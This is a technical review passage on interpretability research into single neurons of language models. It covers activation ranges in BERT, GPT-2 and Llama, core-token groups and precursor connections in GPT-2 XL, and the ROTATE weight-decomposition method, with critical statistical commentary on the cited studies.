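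Separate activation ranges can also correspond to related concepts. Neuron 140 in the same part of the network responds to different kinds of birds at different activations, and Oikarinen and Weng consider it mostly monosemantic (having a single meaning). Even the concepts that neuron 136 responds to may be related, since photographs of sled dogs contain both dogs and snow.

Haider and colleagues looked for such ranges in fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and in Llama-3.2-3B without fine-tuning. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in the hidden state that a layer passes on, not a hidden unit of the feed-forward block. These numbers don't go through a function like GELU, so they can be strongly negative as well as positive. The texts came from five datasets with labelled categories, such as AG-News, which divides news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

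For each number in the hidden state, they collected its values over all texts in a category. The values roughly followed a normal distribution. Its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is 3 for a normal distribution and averaged between 3.2 and 4.0 in Llama, depending on the dataset. Haider and colleagues then assigned each category c the range

[μ_c − 2.5σ_c, μ_c + 2.5σ_c]

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the values for that category. In a normal distribution, this covers almost 99 percent of them.

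In neuron 1525 of Llama, texts near the middle of the Sci/Tech range were about computer chips, those near the top also involved business, and those near the bottom also involved sport or world news. This is more an illustration than a test, because the language model that picked out these themes was given the category labels and each text's position in the range.

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between categories as minimal. Their own figures show that this depends heavily on the model. The table gives the share of comparisons between two categories in which the values overlapped by less than 25 percent or more than 75 percent:

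| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56.1% | 11.8% |
| BERT | AG-News | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama | AG-News | 17.9% | 28.1% |

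BERT and GPT-2, the two models with the clearer separation, had been trained to sort texts into these categories. This training encourages a model to keep the categories apart, especially in its last layers. Llama had no such training, and on Emotions its strong overlap was nearly ten times as common as weak overlap. Separate ranges may therefore be more typical of classifiers than of language models in general.

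To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues set values to zero in the second-to-last layer and measured how well the model still recognised each category. They chose the half of the neurons with the largest average values for the target category in GPT-2, and 30 percent in Llama. Then they zeroed either all values of these neurons or only those within the target category's range. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

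| Model and dataset | Target, all values | Target, range only | Other categories, all values | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

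Zeroing only the range did about as much damage to the target category as zeroing all values, and less to the other categories. It also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text, raising perplexity from 7.0 to about 8 rather than about 12.

Much of this follows from the experiment's design. The range contains nearly all the target category's values, so the effect on the target has to be about the same. The other categories lose fewer values, so they should be damaged less wherever the range lies. The useful result is the size of that difference. In Llama, the other categories still lost between 48 and 66 points.

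Suppose the activations for two categories have the same standard deviation and their means are two standard deviations apart, which is a fairly clear separation. The range of one category still contains 69 percent of the other's values. The means would have to be five standard deviations apart for the ranges not to overlap. A neuron's activation is a single number, so it has little room for many concepts spaced that far apart.

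### Groups within the core-tokens

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, asked a similar question about feed-forward neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. If a neuron's core-tokens form several groups with different meanings, does each group have its own segment of activation?

They divided each neuron's 100 core-tokens into five groups by their embeddings, using Ward's method, which merges tokens into groups while keeping the spread within each group small. Only neurons with at least six tokens in every group qualified, which left 2,194 of the 6,400 neurons in layer 0 and 2,192 in layer 1. They repeated the analysis with groups that GPT-4 formed when prompted to sort the tokens. For each neuron, they then ordered the groups by mean activation:

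| Layer and grouping | Neurons | Lowest group's mean | Highest group's mean | Neurons with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, embeddings | 2,194 | 1.71 | 1.95 | 21.5% |
| Layer 0, GPT-4 | 2,316 | 1.74 | 2.02 | 18.4% |
| Layer 1, embeddings | 2,192 | 1.83 | 2.35 | 31.4% |
| Layer 1, GPT-4 | 1,942 | 1.81 | 2.40 | 29.9% |

If meaning and activation were unrelated, only about 5 percent of neurons should have shown a significant difference, so the two seem to be connected in some neurons. Part of this connection could come from variants of the same word, such as "Management" and "management", which the test counts as independent evidence.

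Pichat and colleagues emphasise the gap between the lowest and highest groups, which averaged 0.82 standard deviations in layer 0 and 1.00 in layer 1 for the embedding groups. But some gap is inevitable when groups are sorted. Dividing 100 tokens at random into five groups of 20 would produce an average gap of about 0.5 standard deviations between the highest and lowest groups, and a wider one if some groups had only six tokens. Sorting could therefore account for more than half of the observed gap.

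They also measured how much the activation ranges of the GPT-4 groups overlap. For each group, they took the interval from its lowest to its highest activation, counted the core-tokens from all groups in that interval, and divided that count by the size of the group. A ratio of 1 would mean that the interval contained no core-tokens from other groups. The average ratios were between 4.9 and 5.1 in layer 0 and between 4.5 and 4.7 in layer 1.

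For five groups of 20 tokens, the highest possible ratio is 5, where every group's interval covers the whole core. Random groups would come close to that. If we pick m of N ranked tokens at random, the interval from the lowest to the highest contains on average

(m − 1)(N + 1)/(m + 1) + 1

tokens. With m = 20 and N = 100 this is about 92, which gives a ratio of 4.6. The groups are thus spread over the neuron's activations about as widely as random groups would be. This measure is sensitive to stray tokens, since one unusually high or low activation can stretch a group's interval, but it leaves little doubt that the groups have no separate segments.

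Working in the other direction, Pichat and colleagues split each core into quarters by activation and averaged the similarity over all pairs of tokens within each quarter:

| Activation | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.349 | 0.375 |
| Second quarter | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Third quarter | 0.364 | 0.396 |
| Highest quarter | 0.393 | 0.426 |

The rise towards the top confirms the group's earlier finding of convergence, using a measure that doesn't depend on neighbours in the ranking. Tokens with nearly equal activation seem to be only very slightly more alike than others. The four quarters average 0.365 in layer 0 and 0.395 in layer 1, compared with 0.38 and 0.42 for immediate neighbours.

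Pichat and colleagues conclude that activation and meaning correspond weakly, and only among the tokens with the highest activations. They call this "intra-neuronal attention" because, in their view, high activation picks out a coherent part of the neuron's category. But the correspondence they measured could arise without any such selection, and no step in calculating a neuron's activation selects among tokens. The term is also unrelated to the model's attention blocks.

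The study has the same limits as the earlier ones on core-tokens, including its use of input embeddings to measure similarity. Pichat and colleagues acknowledge that this measure could be seen as biased towards human categories, and suggest using each layer's own representations instead.

### A neuron as a space of sub-dimensions

In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) develop their earlier explanation of convergence, in which the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly belong to several groups inherited from the previous layer, while weaker tokens belong to only one. They describe a neuron as a "categorical vector space" whose axes are these groups. The axes are not perpendicular, because the groups partly resemble each other.

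Each group, or sub-dimension, consists of the core-tokens that a neuron in layer 1 shares with one of its ten most strongly connected neurons in layer 0. To measure how far a core-token belongs to a group, Pichat and colleagues average its cosine similarity with the group's tokens. If S_k is group k and e_t is the embedding of token t, the score is

s_k(t) = average of cos(e_t, e_u) over all u in S_k

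Pichat and colleagues then average the scores over all of the neuron's groups. The main comparison covers 614 neurons, a tenth of the layer, each with at least three groups of six or more tokens and at least 40 different tokens in its groups. The ten most activating core-tokens averaged 0.427 and the ten least activating 0.399. The difference was positive in 78 percent of neurons and statistically significant in 23 percent. They report an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.24, which means a top token has a higher score than a bottom token about 62 percent of the time.

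Even this small difference could have a simpler cause, because the definition allows a token to be compared with itself. If a token has a similarity of 0.40 with the other nine members of a group of ten, including the token itself raises its score for that group from 0.40 to 0.46. Averaged over three groups, that is an increase of 0.02, most of the observed difference of 0.027. If top tokens belong to these groups more often than bottom tokens do, some of the difference comes from comparing tokens with themselves.

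The geometric argument from the previous section also predicts this difference. If two tokens have cosines c_a and c_b with the neuron's weights and are otherwise unrelated, their expected similarity is c_a·c_b. A token that is better aligned with the weights is therefore more similar to every other core-token, whatever groups they form. Comparing the scores with those for random groups of core-tokens would show whether the inherited groups matter.

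A token can also score high for several groups while belonging to only one, because a typical member of one group scores well on any group that resembles it. For example, the axes u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6) are not perpendicular. A token at (1, 0) lies entirely on u, so its coordinate on v is 0, but its cosine with v is 0.8. Testing the central claim, that the strongest tokens combine several sub-dimensions, therefore requires a measure that distinguishes tokens that belong to several groups from tokens that belong to one group and resemble the others.

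Two other analyses produced more impressive figures. For 612 neurons with exactly three groups, Pichat and colleagues averaged the scores at each rank over all neurons and correlated the averages with rank. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1, was between 0.78 and 0.85. This shows that the average trend is steady, but the trend could still be weak in individual neurons. If a token's score varied by 0.1 around the trend within a neuron, averaging over 612 neurons would reduce that variation to 0.1/√612, or about 0.004. A trend of 0.03 would then be clear in the average even if it were hard to see in most neurons.

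The other analysis used 463 neurons with exactly four groups and looked for the main patterns in the averaged scores. A single factor, on which all four groups rise and fall together, accounted for 93.5 percent of the variance, and a second factor that contrasts some groups with others accounted for 4.8 percent. Pichat and colleagues interpret the first factor as what the groups have in common and the second as the neuron's several meanings. But they numbered the groups by size, so group 1 in one neuron is unrelated in meaning to group 1 in another. Averaging across neurons therefore removes most differences between groups and leaves the general rise with activation. Pichat and colleagues also show similar patterns in several single neurons, which is better evidence.

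### Whether the accounts conflict

Pichat and colleagues call their account an alternative to superposition that doesn't contradict it, but the two are even closer than this suggests. Suppose a neuron in the layer after the four neurons in the earlier example adds the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracts 0.5 and replaces a negative result with zero. Tokens about dogs activate both inputs, so the neuron outputs 1.5. Tokens about democracy, French, rain or chess activate one input each, so it outputs 0.5. For tokens about money, it outputs 0.

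The tokens that activate this neuron most strongly are all alike and belong to the categories of both earlier neurons, while the weaker ones are a mixture, each belonging to only one of the two categories. Ordinary superposition produces this pattern, which Pichat and colleagues report. Their account largely describes how superposition appears in a single neuron. It doesn't explain why the model shares neurons between categories, whereas the superposition explanation is that the model has too few neurons.

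The two accounts do differ on whether each inherited group is coherent by itself. Pichat and colleagues describe each group as fairly coherent, like the animals and the French words in a neuron whose strongest token is "chien". In the dog example, the group inherited from neuron 1 contains dogs, democracy and French, and becomes meaningful only when combined with the group from neuron 2. One could distinguish the two accounts by checking whether the weaker tokens that a neuron shares with a single earlier neuron have a common meaning.

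The separate ranges that Haider and colleagues report seem harder to reconcile with the core-tokens of GPT-2 XL, where tokens with equal activations can be quite different. Pichat and colleagues cite these ranges without objection, although the groups in their own work overlap almost completely.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each group measured. Haider and colleagues drew their main results from the second-to-last layer. When they examined all 12 layers of GPT-2, the categories overlapped in the early layers and began to form distinct ranges around layers 5 and 6. Pichat and colleagues likewise found overlap in the first two layers of a larger GPT-2. The two groups also used different kinds of categories. "Shares" and "Japan" could both occur in a business article and contribute to similar activation values, even though their embeddings have little in common.

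If we already know that a text belongs to one of the dataset's four categories, a value in the Sci/Tech range makes Sci/Tech more likely. But the same value might occur just as often in recipes or love letters, which the dataset doesn't contain, so we can't conclude that the range means technology. Testing that would require taking all texts with values in the range and counting how many are about technology.

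### Splitting a neuron's weights into channels

These studies all start from recorded activations. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, instead look for a neuron's meanings in its weights. Their method, ROTATE, splits a weight vector into directions they call vocabulary channels, each of which concerns a small set of tokens.

Like Davies, they multiply a direction by the language-modelling head to give every token a score. They then look for directions whose scores have a high kurtosis, which means that a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest hardly differ. If 10 tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 have a score of 1 and the others have a score of 0, the kurtosis is 98. If the direction mixes two such groups, so that 20 tokens have a score of 1, the kurtosis falls to 48. Separating the groups would therefore raise the kurtosis.

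Some evidence supports using kurtosis as a guide. Earlier research had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that promote a single concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than the kurtosis of 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers in Llama, and 95 percent in OLMo.

ROTATE starts with the neuron's weight vector w and searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

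−λ·log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a high kurtosis. The rest penalises directions far from w, because otherwise the search could settle on any direction with a high kurtosis, even one unrelated to the neuron. λ sets the balance between the two. Once the search has found a channel, ROTATE hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, so that it doesn't find the same channel twice. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches for every weight vector, so the number of channels doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has.

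They applied this to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models have gated neurons, and the tests of what activates a neuron used the gate weights. Gemma uses the same embeddings for input and output, so its token scores also show which input embeddings point along a channel. This makes the method meaningful for Gemma's early layers as well.

To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe it from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and from texts that activate it. A language model then wrote 40 examples that fit the description and 40 neutral ones. They ran all 80 through the model under study and recorded the neuron's highest activation in each. The channel passed if the average was significantly higher for the examples that fit.

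A separate test measured how much of the neuron's behaviour the channels cover. For each of 100 texts that strongly activate the neuron, a language model received the description of the best-matching channel and four descriptions of channels from other neurons, and chose the one that it judged to explain the activation. The table shows the share of channels that passed the first test and the share of correct choices in the second. The comparison method uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to express a model's internal states as sums of a few features from a large learned set.

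| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Passed, better SAE version | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Passed, random | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Correct choice, ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Correct choice, better SAE version | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Correct choice, random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

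ROTATE did better than the alternatives throughout, but in Gemma more than half of its channels failed the test with 40 examples of each kind. The test is also lenient, because with that many examples a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations is enough to pass. A channel can therefore pass even if its description captures only a small part of what activates the neuron. The random baseline of 17 to 25 percent is well above the 5 percent expected if the two sets of examples activated the neuron equally. Although ROTATE finds its channels without running any text through the model, their descriptions rely partly on recorded activations.

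Stronger evidence comes from removing channels. If v has length 1, one can take its contribution out of the weights by replacing w with

w − (w·v)v

Suppose w = (2, 1) and v = (1, 0). The new weights are (0, 1), so an input of (1, 0) no longer activates the neuron, while an input of (0, 1) has the same effect as before. Avrahamy and colleagues matched each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating inputs to the channel it aligned with best. Removing that channel brought the activation close to zero, and removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. Some drop was inevitable because they chose the channel for its alignment with the input, but the drop could have been much smaller, and removing a channel could easily have reduced the activation for inputs matched to other channels too.

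This result is evidence against the idea that the tokens in a mixed extension share a property that humans have no word for. If a single property activated the neuron, removing one channel should weaken its response to all its inputs. The result fits both superposition and the sub-dimensions of Pichat and colleagues, since in either case a neuron's weights combine several separable directions.

The channels also describe more than a neuron's strongest activations. Avrahamy and colleagues merged them into one description for the neuron's positive activations and one for its negative activations. They compared these with descriptions that Choi and colleagues had written for Llama's neurons from the texts that activate them most. On inputs ranked between 100 and 500 by activation, a language model chose the ROTATE descriptions in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. Against a baseline that combined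 top-activating texts with the token scores of the weights, ROTATE was nearly tied on the 100 strongest inputs and clearly ahead on the weaker ones.

ROTATE also works for neurons without a gate, such as those in GPT-2 XL, which likewise uses the same embeddings for input and output. Running it on the first layer would give each neuron groups of tokens that don't depend on OpenAI's recordings or the cutoff at 100. If the core-tokens of a neuron like layer 0, neuron 0 divided neatly among its channels, the weights would explain why they include both names beginning with M and words about websites.

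## How core-tokens derive from neurons in the previous layer

Pichat and colleagues hold that when a neuron's extension contains several groups of tokens, those groups come from neurons in the previous layer. They first looked for evidence of this in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, submitted in December 2024, and returned to the question in two papers in early 2025.

In the December study, each of the 6,400 neurons in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL is a destination neuron. Its precursors are the ten neurons in layer 0 with the strongest connections to it. This gives 64,000 pairs out of about 41 million possible pairs. Every neuron again has 100 core-tokens. A token that is in the cores of both neurons in a pair is a taken-token. The later papers call the precursor's other core-tokens its left-tokens.

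### The strength of a connection

A neuron in layer 0 reaches layer 1 only through the 1,600 shared numbers, which it changes through its output weights and the destination neuron reads through its input weights. OpenAI's definition of the connection weight, which Pichat and colleagues adopted, combines the two sets of weights:

C_ij = v_i · (g ⊙ w_j)

Here v_i contains the output weights of precursor i, w_j the input weights of destination neuron j, and g the scale of the layer normalization before the second feed-forward block. The formula multiplies each of the precursor's 1,600 output weights by the matching entries of g and w_j, then adds up the products. It is the same as the formula for a token's input weight, with v_i in place of the token's embedding.

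Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of 1,600, with v_i = (2, −1), g = (1, 0.5) and w_j = (3, 4). Then g ⊙ w_j = (3, 2) and the connection weight is 6 − 2 = 4. A precursor with an activation of 1.5 would add 1.5 × 4 = 6 to the destination neuron's sum, before layer normalization rescales the contribution. If the connection weight were −4, the precursor would subtract 6. The ten strongest positive connections therefore exclude precursors that keep tokens out of the core by lowering this sum.

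### Priming, attention and phasing

Pichat and colleagues write the destination neuron's weighted sum as Σ(w·x) + a and derive three factors from it. They derive "priming" from the precursors' activations, x, and name it after the psychological finding that one stimulus can make a related one easier to process. They derive "attention" from the connection weights, w, and "phasing" from the summation sign. Phasing means that several precursors respond to the same token and reinforce each other.

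"Attention" here is unrelated to attention heads. The connection weights are fixed after training, whereas an attention head calculates new weights for every text. The group later used the term "inter-neuronal attention", which is a little less likely to confuse readers.

For each factor, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the core-tokens' activation in the destination neuron:

| Factor | Measure for each core-token | Correlation |
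|---|---|---|
| Priming | Its activations in the ten precursors, added up | 0.94 |
| Attention | The connection weights of the precursors that share it, added up | 0.999 |
| Phasing | The number of precursors that share it | 0.976 within neurons, 0.989 overall |

The more strongly a precursor is connected to its destination neuron, the more core-tokens the two neurons share (a correlation of 0.989), and the wider the range of activations that the shared tokens have in the destination neuron (0.988). Pichat and colleagues compare the second result to Robert Nosofsky's model of human categorization, in which attention to a dimension stretches it, making things that differ along it easier to tell apart.

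The wider range may simply be due to stronger precursors sharing more tokens, since more tokens normally cover a wider range. If activations were evenly spread, two random core-tokens would on average span a third of the core's range, and five would span two thirds. Testing whether connection strength has an effect of its own would require comparing precursors that share the same number of tokens.

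The measures for attention and phasing are also hard to tell apart, because attention is scored by summing connection weights. The sum depends heavily on the number of precursors, which is what phasing measures. For example, a token in the core of one precursor with a connection weight of 5 scores 5 for attention, while a token in the cores of three precursors with weights of 2 each scores 6, even though each of its connections is weaker. Averaging the weights would have kept the two measures separate.

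Pichat and colleagues put all three factors into one regression and obtained standardized coefficients of 0.86 for phasing, 0.56 for attention and 0.65 for priming. The squared correlations were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.54, which add up to 2.03. The sum could not exceed 1 if the factors were unrelated. The researchers suspect that the factors are highly correlated, report that the residuals failed their tests of normality, and call the results illustrative only.

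The regression figures are also inconsistent. In an ordinary regression, multiplying each factor's coefficient by its correlation with the outcome and adding the products gives the share of variance that the factors jointly explain. Here that sum is 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.56 × 0.87 + 0.65 × 0.73, or about 1.70, but the share can't exceed 1. Either some of the figures are wrong or they are mislabeled. They don't justify ranking the factors, or calling them equally important as Pichat and colleagues tentatively do.

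### Knives, mortars and cleavers

In one of the group's examples of how phasing is supposed to work, the core of one precursor contains weapons ("knife", "gun", "mortar", "bomb", "axe", "cleaver", "sword" and "grenade"). The core of another contains kitchen utensils ("cleaver", "spatula", "colander", "knife", "mixer" and "mortar"). The two cores share "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver", which then form their own group in the destination neuron.

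The example gives no activations, so let us assume that each precursor has an activation of 2 for its own tokens and 0 for all others, and that both connection weights are 1. With a bias of −2.5, the destination neuron calculates:

| Token | Weapons | Utensils | Sum with bias | After GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| gun | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| spatula | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
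| spoon | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.02 |

Only the shared tokens activate the neuron. If the bias were 0, the sum would be 4 for "knife" and 2 each for "gun" and "spatula". All weapons and utensils would then activate the neuron, and the shared tokens would activate it most strongly. The same two precursors can produce an intersection or a union, depending on the bias.

Pichat and colleagues use a separate term, complementation, for cases where precursors contribute different tokens. One might contribute "manager" and another "director", or one "love" and another "hate". Some of their examples depend on spelling ("Said" and "id") or sound ("bee" and "Eve"), and they see no human logic in pairing "manager" with "ID". With categories this varied, it is hard to think of two tokens that wouldn't count as complementary. The group presents the examples as illustrations of what might happen, and they are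 not evidence that it does.

"Mortar" also illustrates a problem with using averages to study phasing. The word means a weapon in some texts and a bowl in others. Suppose the weapons neuron has an activation of 4 when it means a weapon and 0 when it means a bowl, and the utensils neuron does the opposite. If both meanings are equally common, the token has a mean activation of 2 in each neuron, just like "knife". The averages would suggest that the two neurons respond to "mortar" together, even though they never activate in the same text.

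### Why the correlations are so high

Correlations of 0.94 and 0.999 are unusually high for data this noisy, probably mainly because Pichat and colleagues averaged over thousands of neurons before correlating. By their description, they took the average for each rank from 1 to 100 across the destination neurons and compared these averages.

A toy case with five neurons and three tokens each shows how misleading this can be. The tokens are in order of their activation in the destination neuron, and the table gives their summed activation in the precursors:

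| | Lowest token | Middle token | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neurons 4 and 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all five | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The averages rise steadily, so their rank correlation is exactly 1. Yet in two of the five neurons the relation is perfectly reversed.

Averaging also removes scatter, as it did in the group's scores for sub-dimensions. If every neuron follows the same straight line with independent scatter around it, and the correlation within a single neuron is r, the correlation between averages over N neurons is about

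r_N = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/N)

For N = 6,400, a correlation of 0.10 within neurons becomes 0.99 after averaging. A correlation of 0.03 within neurons would be expected to produce an averaged correlation of 0.94, and 0.27 would be expected to produce 0.999. The real correlations within neurons may be higher, because neurons share tokens and their scatter is unlikely to be fully independent. But the published figures are also consistent with a relation that is barely noticeable in most neurons. Pichat and colleagues note that the line is less pronounced in the single neurons they plot. The group's earlier work on similarity also found a smooth averaged curve alongside correlations of only about 0.1 within neurons.

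The correlation of 0.976 for phasing is too high to come from the individual tokens, although it looks more convincing because it was calculated for each neuron separately and was positive in 99.45 percent of them. If 75 of a neuron's 100 core-tokens were in none of the precursors' cores, 15 were in one, 6 were in two and 4 were in three, the ties would limit Spearman's correlation to about 0.76, even if activation rose perfectly with the number of precursors. To reach 0.976, the tokens would have to be spread almost evenly over five different numbers of precursors.

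A likely explanation is that they first averaged the activations of all tokens with the same number of precursors. That might leave only three or four points per neuron, and three points fall in rising order by chance one time in six. Chance can't explain 99 percent of neurons, so the tendency is probably real, but 0.976 doesn't measure its strength.

The correlations for precursors may also rest on very few points. If there is one average for each of the ten ranks of connection weight, an order that is perfect except for one swapped pair of neighbours gives a rank correlation of 1 − 12/990 = 0.988, the same as the figure for the range of activations.

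Some positive relation also follows from arithmetic. When a connection weight is positive, a higher activation in the precursor must raise the destination neuron's sum, and two such precursors raise it more than one does. Pichat and colleagues say they derived the three factors from the formula. The formula doesn't determine how much the ten precursors matter compared with the other 6,390. Suppose each of the ten adds 0.5 for a certain token, and each of the others adds or subtracts 0.05 at random. The ten add 5 in total, but the others together typically add or subtract about 4, because 0.05 × √6,390 is 4.0. The core could then contain many tokens that none of the ten precursors respond to.

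### How many tokens two cores share

The number of shared tokens is more informative than the correlations because it has a clear baseline. Two random sets of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 would share about 0.2 tokens on average (100 × 100/50,257).

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, counted the taken-tokens in all 64,000 pairs. In 54,993 of them, or 86 percent, the precursor and destination neuron shared fewer than six core-tokens, compared with 5 percent under the null hypothesis. They call this categorical selectivity and interpret it as a sign that the destination neuron extracts only a small part of the precursor's category.

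The other 14 percent of pairs share far more tokens than the random baseline predicts. Two random cores would share six or more tokens less than once in ten million pairs, so one would expect no such pairs among 64,000. Pichat and colleagues found 9,007. Even if the remaining pairs shared nothing, the average overlap would be at least 9,007 × 6/64,000, or 0.84 tokens, more than four times the baseline.

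The baseline of 0.2 is probably too low, since some tokens are likely to appear in far more cores than others. If all cores drew evenly on only 10,000 tokens, two cores would share one token on average, and fewer than 40 of the 64,000 pairs would share six or more, far fewer than the 9,007 observed. This result is the best evidence in the three papers that the cores of connected neurons are related.

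The 14 percent figure doesn't yet show that the connection is responsible for the shared tokens. That would require the same count for pairs of neurons with connection weights near zero. If 14 percent of those pairs also shared six or more tokens, the strength of the connection would be irrelevant. The correlation of 0.989 between connection strength and the number of shared tokens suggests that strength does matter, but it covers only the ten strongest precursors and is based only on averages. The full count needs only the published weights and lists of tokens.

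### Whether the shared tokens form a group

Pichat and colleagues call the selection of taken-tokens "clipping", in analogy to cutting out a figure from the background of a picture. If the destination neuron takes over a coherent part of the precursor's category, the taken-tokens should be more alike than the precursor's core as a whole. In the 9,007 pairs with at least six taken-tokens, the average cosine similarities were:

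| Source of the embeddings | Taken-tokens | All core-tokens of the precursor | Left-tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.537 | 0.399 | 0.394 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.681 | 0.585 | 0.581 |
| BERT | 0.907 | 0.892 | 0.892 |

In GPT-2 XL's embeddings, in 95 percent of the pairs the taken-tokens were more similar to each other than the core-tokens as a whole, significantly so in 81 percent. The core is a much better baseline than the fixed value of 0.5 used in the group's first study, because the same number of core-tokens picked at random would, on average, be as similar to each other as the whole core. The difference of 0.14 therefore needs an explanation.

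Convergence explains a little of the similarity among the tokens a neuron takes. If priming works as the group describes, a neuron is more likely to take strongly activating tokens, which are also somewhat more alike. But in layer 0, tokens in the strongest quarter of a core are only about 0.04 more similar to each other than those in the weakest quarter. Variants of the same word could explain more, because a neuron that takes "order" will often also take "ordered" and "ordering".

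Another possible cause is that the taken-tokens strongly activate two neurons instead of one, so their embeddings probably have more in common whether or not the neurons are connected. A fair control would use an unconnected neuron in layer 1 that happens to share as many tokens with the precursor. If the difference were again about 0.14, we could learn nothing about the connection from the similarity among the taken-tokens. The test also excludes the 86 percent of pairs with fewer than six taken-tokens.

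The researchers then looked for the grouping in the embeddings, using pairs of neurons where between 15 and 85 percent of the precursor's core-tokens were taken. They first used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. They added two variables to the 1,600 embedding dimensions to mark each token as taken or left, and gave these variables extra weight so that an axis separating the two groups would appear. On average, 36 percent of the embedding dimensions were associated with the taken-tokens and 64 percent with the left-tokens.

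With 1,600 dimensions and only 100 tokens, however, some dimensions will be associated with any division of the tokens, even a random one. Pichat and colleagues acknowledge that the data only partly met the conditions for this analysis and recommend caution.

They therefore tried a second method, t-SNE, which places the tokens on a two-dimensional map and tends to keep close neighbours together. They divided each map into quadrants. In 87 percent of 1,610 pairs, the centre of the taken-tokens lay in a different quadrant from the centre of the left-tokens.

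This percentage may come mostly from geometry. If the axes cross at the average position of all 100 tokens, the centres of any two groups that make up the core must lie on opposite sides of that point. For example, if 20 taken-tokens have their centre at (4, 2), the 80 left-tokens must have theirs at (−1, −0.5). Even if the two centres were placed independently, they would fall in different quadrants 75 percent of the time. Shuffling the labels "taken" and "left" among the tokens would have shown what percentage to expect.

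Neuron 10 in layer 1 takes "reimburse", "subsidy", "insured", "deductible", "coverage" and "obamacare" from precursor 3537, a group clearly about health insurance. Neuron 93 takes "wiki", "encyclopedia", "subscribe", "tweet" and "emails" from precursor 6010. Because Pichat and colleagues chose these examples, we can't infer from them how common such clear groups are. But the examples do show that at least some pairs of neurons share a recognisable subject.

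### Several precursors and one new category

In *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025), neuron 121 in layer 1 combines tokens from several precursors. GPT-4o labeled its category "unverified assertions". One precursor, neuron 3721, responds to legal terms such as "patent", "lawsuit", "plaintiff" and "liability". Neuron 121 takes "claims", "accusations", "allegations" and "alleging" from it, but not the general words for courts and lawyers. "Claim" and "allegedly" are also in the cores of two other precursors. The paper calls this formation of a new category "restructuring".

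The labels are less reliable than the tokens. Neuron 1 of layer 1 is labelled "cultural and social contexts". It takes "Argentine", "Luis" and "Juan" from one precursor, "transfer" and "stint" from another, and "goalkeeper", "relegation" and "Southampton" from a third. Pichat and colleagues describe these as three distinct and complementary groups: Latin American and Spanish names, employment, and football. All of the tokens listed here could easily appear in a football report, so the neuron may respond to one subject, in which case the three groups come from the labelling.

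The same doubt applies to neuron 49, which GPT-4o labelled "catastrophic phenomena" and whose core includes "havoc", "turmoil" and "insurgents". It takes "spiral", "scourge" and "ginny" from one precursor, and these have the label "magical and mystical elements" because Ginny is a character in *Harry Potter*. But "scourge" and "spiral" are ordinary words in news about disasters and violence, so only "ginny" needs a magical explanation.

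The paper reports three statistical results. The first, "partial confluence", is that groups of taken-tokens from different precursors of the same neuron have an average similarity of 0.453. This is below the 0.537 within a group, as expected if each precursor contributes something different. It is above the 0.399 within a precursor's core, but the destination neuron's own core is a better baseline because it contains all these tokens. Tokens with comparable activations in a layer 1 core have an average similarity of about 0.395, so tokens from different precursors are slightly more alike than other tokens in the core, perhaps because the groups contain variants of the same words.

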